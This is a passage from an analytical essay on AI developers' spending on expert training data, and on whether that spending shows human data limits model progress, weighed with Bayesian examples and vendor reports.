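A developer with no firm view of its own may buy because its competitors do. Exclusive deals are some evidence of this. If a developer pays four times the usual price so that nobody else can have a set of tasks, three-quarters of the bill is for exclusivity. (Some of that may be for secrecy, since a vendor's other customers could learn what the developer is working on.)

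DePue expects this kind of competition to grow. He thinks the leading models have seemed so alike because they learned from much the same internet, and that they will diverge as each developer collects data the others can't get.

The trade is also spreading to China. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data vendors, describes UniPat, a company less than a year old that was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba rumoured to be the lead investor. The report puts the Chinese boom about half a year behind Silicon Valley's. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

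Developers who watch one another closely may start buying expert data because others do, whether or not the data is useful. Ten such developers don't have ten independent opinions about whether models need experts, so the number of buyers is weaker evidence than it seems.

### When a weak belief is enough

Suppose a batch of expert data costs $C$ and would earn the developer $V$ if it works. Buying it makes sense whenever the developer's estimate of the chance of success, $p$, satisfies

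$$p > \frac{C}{V}$$

In an invented example, a developer can spend $200 million on data that would bring a $2 billion gain if it worked. Any chance of success above 10% justifies the purchase, so the developer could think the data will probably fail and still be right to buy it.

Expert data costs little compared with the compute developers buy for research and training, so the threshold is often low. It looks even lower to anyone who accepts the sales pitch of Mechanize, which sells environments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* quotes the company describing its potential market as the roughly $18 trillion that US workers earn each year. A developer that hoped to capture a thousandth of that, $18 billion, could justify spending $1 billion for a 6% chance of doing so.

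Some developers seem to have bought data before measuring whether it helped. 虎嗅网 reports that they are now calculating their return on data and running ablations, in which they train a model with and without a batch of data to see what difference it makes. Some found the data so disordered that they blacklisted the supplier. Orders that continue after such a test are good evidence that the data helps current models, while those placed before any test show only that developers hoped it would.

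### Measuring models and making them safe

Developers would need some experts to check the results even if their models learned everything from experience. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that existing test sets cover barely or not at all. The true figure is probably lower, because Mercor sells tests and says its list of existing ones is incomplete.

Tests also need repair. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software faults for models to fix, after a check of 138 of its tasks found real problems in 59.4% of them. Safety work needs people too, such as the contractors who try to provoke bad behaviour from Anthropic's models.

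But measurement probably explains only a small part of the spending on environments. If training requests outnumber test requests by ten or twenty to one, as one vendor's employee told Barber and Denain, tests make up 5% to 9% of requests. The share could be higher for expert work outside environments, where grading and safety evaluation are more common.

### More practice can mean more experts

A developer who is convinced that models learn best from their own attempts still needs tasks for them to attempt and a way to score the results. In most professions, that means paying people to write standards for good work. Developers have spent billions of dollars on such standards, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a magazine feature.

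MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote* makes the related point that reinforcement learning is a way of manufacturing data, in which a developer uses compute to generate attempts and a verifier picks out the good ones. Its conclusion that models need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field is less convincing. The process needs a verifier in every field, and an expert can help build one without providing any demonstrations.

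Spending on experts can therefore rise while models take over most of the work of making tasks. Here is an invented example:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written by experts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expert hours per expert-written task | 5 | 15 |
| Tasks written by models | 0 | 9,000 |
| Total expert hours | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Expert hours per task, all tasks | 5 | 1.5 |

The developer's bill for experts triples because only the hardest tasks still need them, but the average task takes 70% less expert time. An outsider who saw only the vendor's invoices would conclude that the developer had become more dependent on experts.

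### Forecasts that include paid human work

One of the best-known forecasts of very fast AI progress contains a large bill for human data. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a fictional developer called OpenBrain. In January 2027 it trains a model on machine-made data and gives it constant practice at video games, coding and research. It also pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks. A footnote gives the sum:

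$$20{,}000 \text{ full-time workers} \times \$100 \text{ an hour} \times 2{,}000 \text{ hours} = \$4 \text{ billion a year}$$

Two months later, OpenBrain has fully automated coding and quickly builds environments to train its models in their weaker skills, such as judging which research to pursue. Superintelligence arrives before the end of the year. The forecasters added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

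*AI 2027* presents the payments as something a developer on the verge of automating its own research would do. It doesn't use data spending to indicate how close that outcome is. Someone who saw only the $4 billion might take it as proof that OpenBrain's models couldn't learn without people.

Real spending looks smaller than in the scenario. The daily payments that Lora Kelley reported buy Mercor roughly 42,000 to 47,000 hours of work, equivalent to 5,000 to 6,000 people working eight-hour days. That is about a quarter of OpenBrain's workforce, and it serves all of Mercor's customers together. But the $4 billion is a tenth of the $40 billion that OpenBrain spends on compute in the scenario in 2026, which is close to the ratio implied by OpenAI's plans for 2025.

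The largest purchases of human data might come after an intelligence explosion. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought expects automated researchers to find much more efficient ways to learn, though a shortage of human data might delay the start of that process. The resulting systems would still have to learn how particular jobs work. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, yielding about 300 years of experience per job within four months.

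At *AI 2027*'s rate of $100 an hour, recording 1,000 people in one occupation full-time for four months would cost about $67 million. Doing this for all 923 occupations on the US government's list would cost about $62 billion, though people already paid to do the job might accept much less to wear a camera.

DePue's forecast of more than $100 billion a year by 2030 assumes no such breakthrough in learning. So people with very different views of how AI will develop predict the same thing about spending.

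### What the sellers predict

Vendors forecast lasting demand, and they profit when investors and customers believe them. When Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million, he wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He also suggested that if other companies get as much out of AI as Mercor does, the economy could grow at close to double-digit rates over the next five years. So even a vendor's forecast of growing demand for experts doesn't imply slow progress in AI.

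Mercor expects developers of foundation models to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91% in early 2026, according to 茄子. The smaller share doesn't show whether Mercor expects developers to need fewer experts, because developers would still be paying it more than they do now if its total revenue grew more than about 2.8 times.

High valuations don't clearly show that investors expect lasting demand either. DePue writes that by the time developers no longer need data, "it's probably over for everything else too". An investor who agrees might buy shares in a data vendor while expecting demand for experts to disappear, because other investments would do no better when it did.

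Commercial interests don't all push people towards the same conclusion. Patel has invested in Mechanize, according to Mowshowitz, and the data vendor Labelbox sponsors his podcast. Yet he sees the success of such companies as a sign of a serious weakness in models.

### How much a rise in spending should change one's mind

These explanations make rising spending a weak signal, and invented probabilities can illustrate how weak. In a simplified case, either human data limits progress or models' own experience drives it. Someone who initially favors neither possibility gives each a 50% chance.

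Suppose spending on experts would have a 90% chance of rising if human data were the limit. If experience drove progress, the chance might be 70%, since developers would still have products to sell, rivals to match and tasks to write. After seeing a rise, the probability that human data is the limit becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

The rise has moved the estimate by only six percentage points. If a reader thinks 70% is too high and uses 50% instead, the estimate is only 64%.

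Several years of growth aren't much stronger evidence than one. With the original figures, it would take nine independent observations of this strength to raise the probability from 50% to 90%. Successive years aren't independent, because the same products and rivalries keep pushing spending up.

A fall in spending would be more informative. On the same assumptions, a fall has a 10% chance if human data limits progress and a 30% chance if experience drives it, so seeing one would lower the estimated probability that human data is the limit from 50% to 25%. Observers would first have to rule out other causes, such as one vendor losing customers to another or developers moving the work in-house.

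Another kind of observation can have as large an effect without waiting for spending to fall. Suppose the human hours behind each training task decline in some field while models continue to improve at it. If the chance of seeing this is 20% when human data is the limit and 60% when experience drives progress, then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 25\%$$

The total amount spent is much weaker evidence of developers' expectations than what the money buys. Someone who saw both rising spending and falling hours per task should arrive at an estimate of about 30%, if the two observations are independent.

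### More informative observations

The table lists five things that would help to separate the two possibilities.

| What to watch | If human data limits progress | If experience drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| What developers buy | Demonstrations keep a large share | Tasks and graders replace demonstrations |
| Human work per task | Steady or rising | Falling while models improve |
| Price of equally difficult tasks | Steady or rising | Falling as models do more of the writing |
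| Fields where developers bought no data | Models lag behind | Models improve there too |
| Fields where spending has dropped | Progress slows | Progress continues |

**The mix of purchases** has shifted towards products that let models learn from experience. 虎嗅网 describes demand moving from labels to tasks, environments and verifiers, and Scale's report that nearly half its new projects involve environments is consistent with that. But the older work continues. On 30 November 2026, in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer Horgan (2026) published a recruiting email about Mercor's network of generalists, who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' output.

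A developer's purchases also don't show how it trains its models. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning versus producing demonstrations. Another said that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. A vendor could sell the same environment to two developers with opposite views of how models should learn.

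**Human work per task** seems to be falling for some tasks and rising for others. Automated systems at DeepSeek and elsewhere build thousands of tasks with little human writing, while some rubrics take people much longer to write because it has become so hard to find tasks the models fail. Both changes could be happening at once, as in the invented example, with models writing the easier tasks and people spending longer on the rest. Averages that leave out machine-written tasks would then suggest a growing need for experts even as experts' share of the total shrank.

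Prices are hard to compare because the product keeps changing. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 in January 2026. By November, 虎嗅网 was reporting prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a full record of someone's operations at work. The founder of one profitable AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend told him to stop making products and sell data.

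These records cost about as much as tasks, but they are a different product. Hourly rates are also hard to interpret, because the fees of up to $400 an hour that PYMNTS reported for lawyers could reflect scarcer experts, harder work or both. A useful price series would follow tasks of the same kind that take experts the same time to solve.

Informed people disagree most about **transfer to other fields**. Amodei said in February that Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from work that programs can check to work that they can't. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that current models don't seem like narrow savants, and are reasonably good at most parts of AI research while excelling at some. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on that episode, also rejects the idea that models learn only what they have checkable examples of.

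Forethought argues that data shortages won't stop an intelligence explosion, but it judges that generalisation from reinforcement learning is still fairly limited. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended tasks that resemble one another and draw on shared skills, which is sensible advice if training on one task mainly improves performance on similar tasks.

Cybersecurity shows why the matter is hard to settle. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional model becomes good at hacking because of its training in coding and web browsing. DePue credits Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity largely to data collected for that purpose. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what data Anthropic bought.

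Mercor found that test sets cover lawyers' work far better than legal secretaries', which suggests an experiment. If developers have bought data in the same pattern, a new test of secretarial work would show how much models had learned about it from data on lawyers. But a developer may have bought private data on secretaries' work, and some secretarial tasks may be easier than lawyers'.

Spending on expert demonstrations should fall once a model is better than the best professionals, because their demonstrations can no longer improve it. Forethought compares existing human skill to a reservoir that developers have been drawing on. The tasks that experts write may remain useful for longer, because people can often set and check a problem that they can't solve.

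Progress in mathematics may have continued after spending on expert data fell. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the market for mathematics data might be shrinking, and OpenAI's results came months later. But the interviewee wasn't sure, and OpenAI may have been collecting harder problems through other channels.

Demand for expert data in software engineering has changed but not disappeared. AI developers wanted fewer exercises that end when the tests pass and more that reproduce a programmer's working day, with a code editor, a shared repository and a list of tasks. As models master one part of an occupation, developers can start buying data for the next part, so spending in a field may stay high long after models have surpassed its experts at the tasks developers first paid for.

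Vendors' sales may reveal little about AI research, the field that matters most for forecasts of rapid progress. Barber and Denain list existing expertise, for example in AI research, among developers' reasons for building environments themselves. Forethought expects that if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, automating AI research may require recordings of researchers' screens or environments for most parts of their work. Developers already employ these researchers, so they could collect all of this without paying a vendor.
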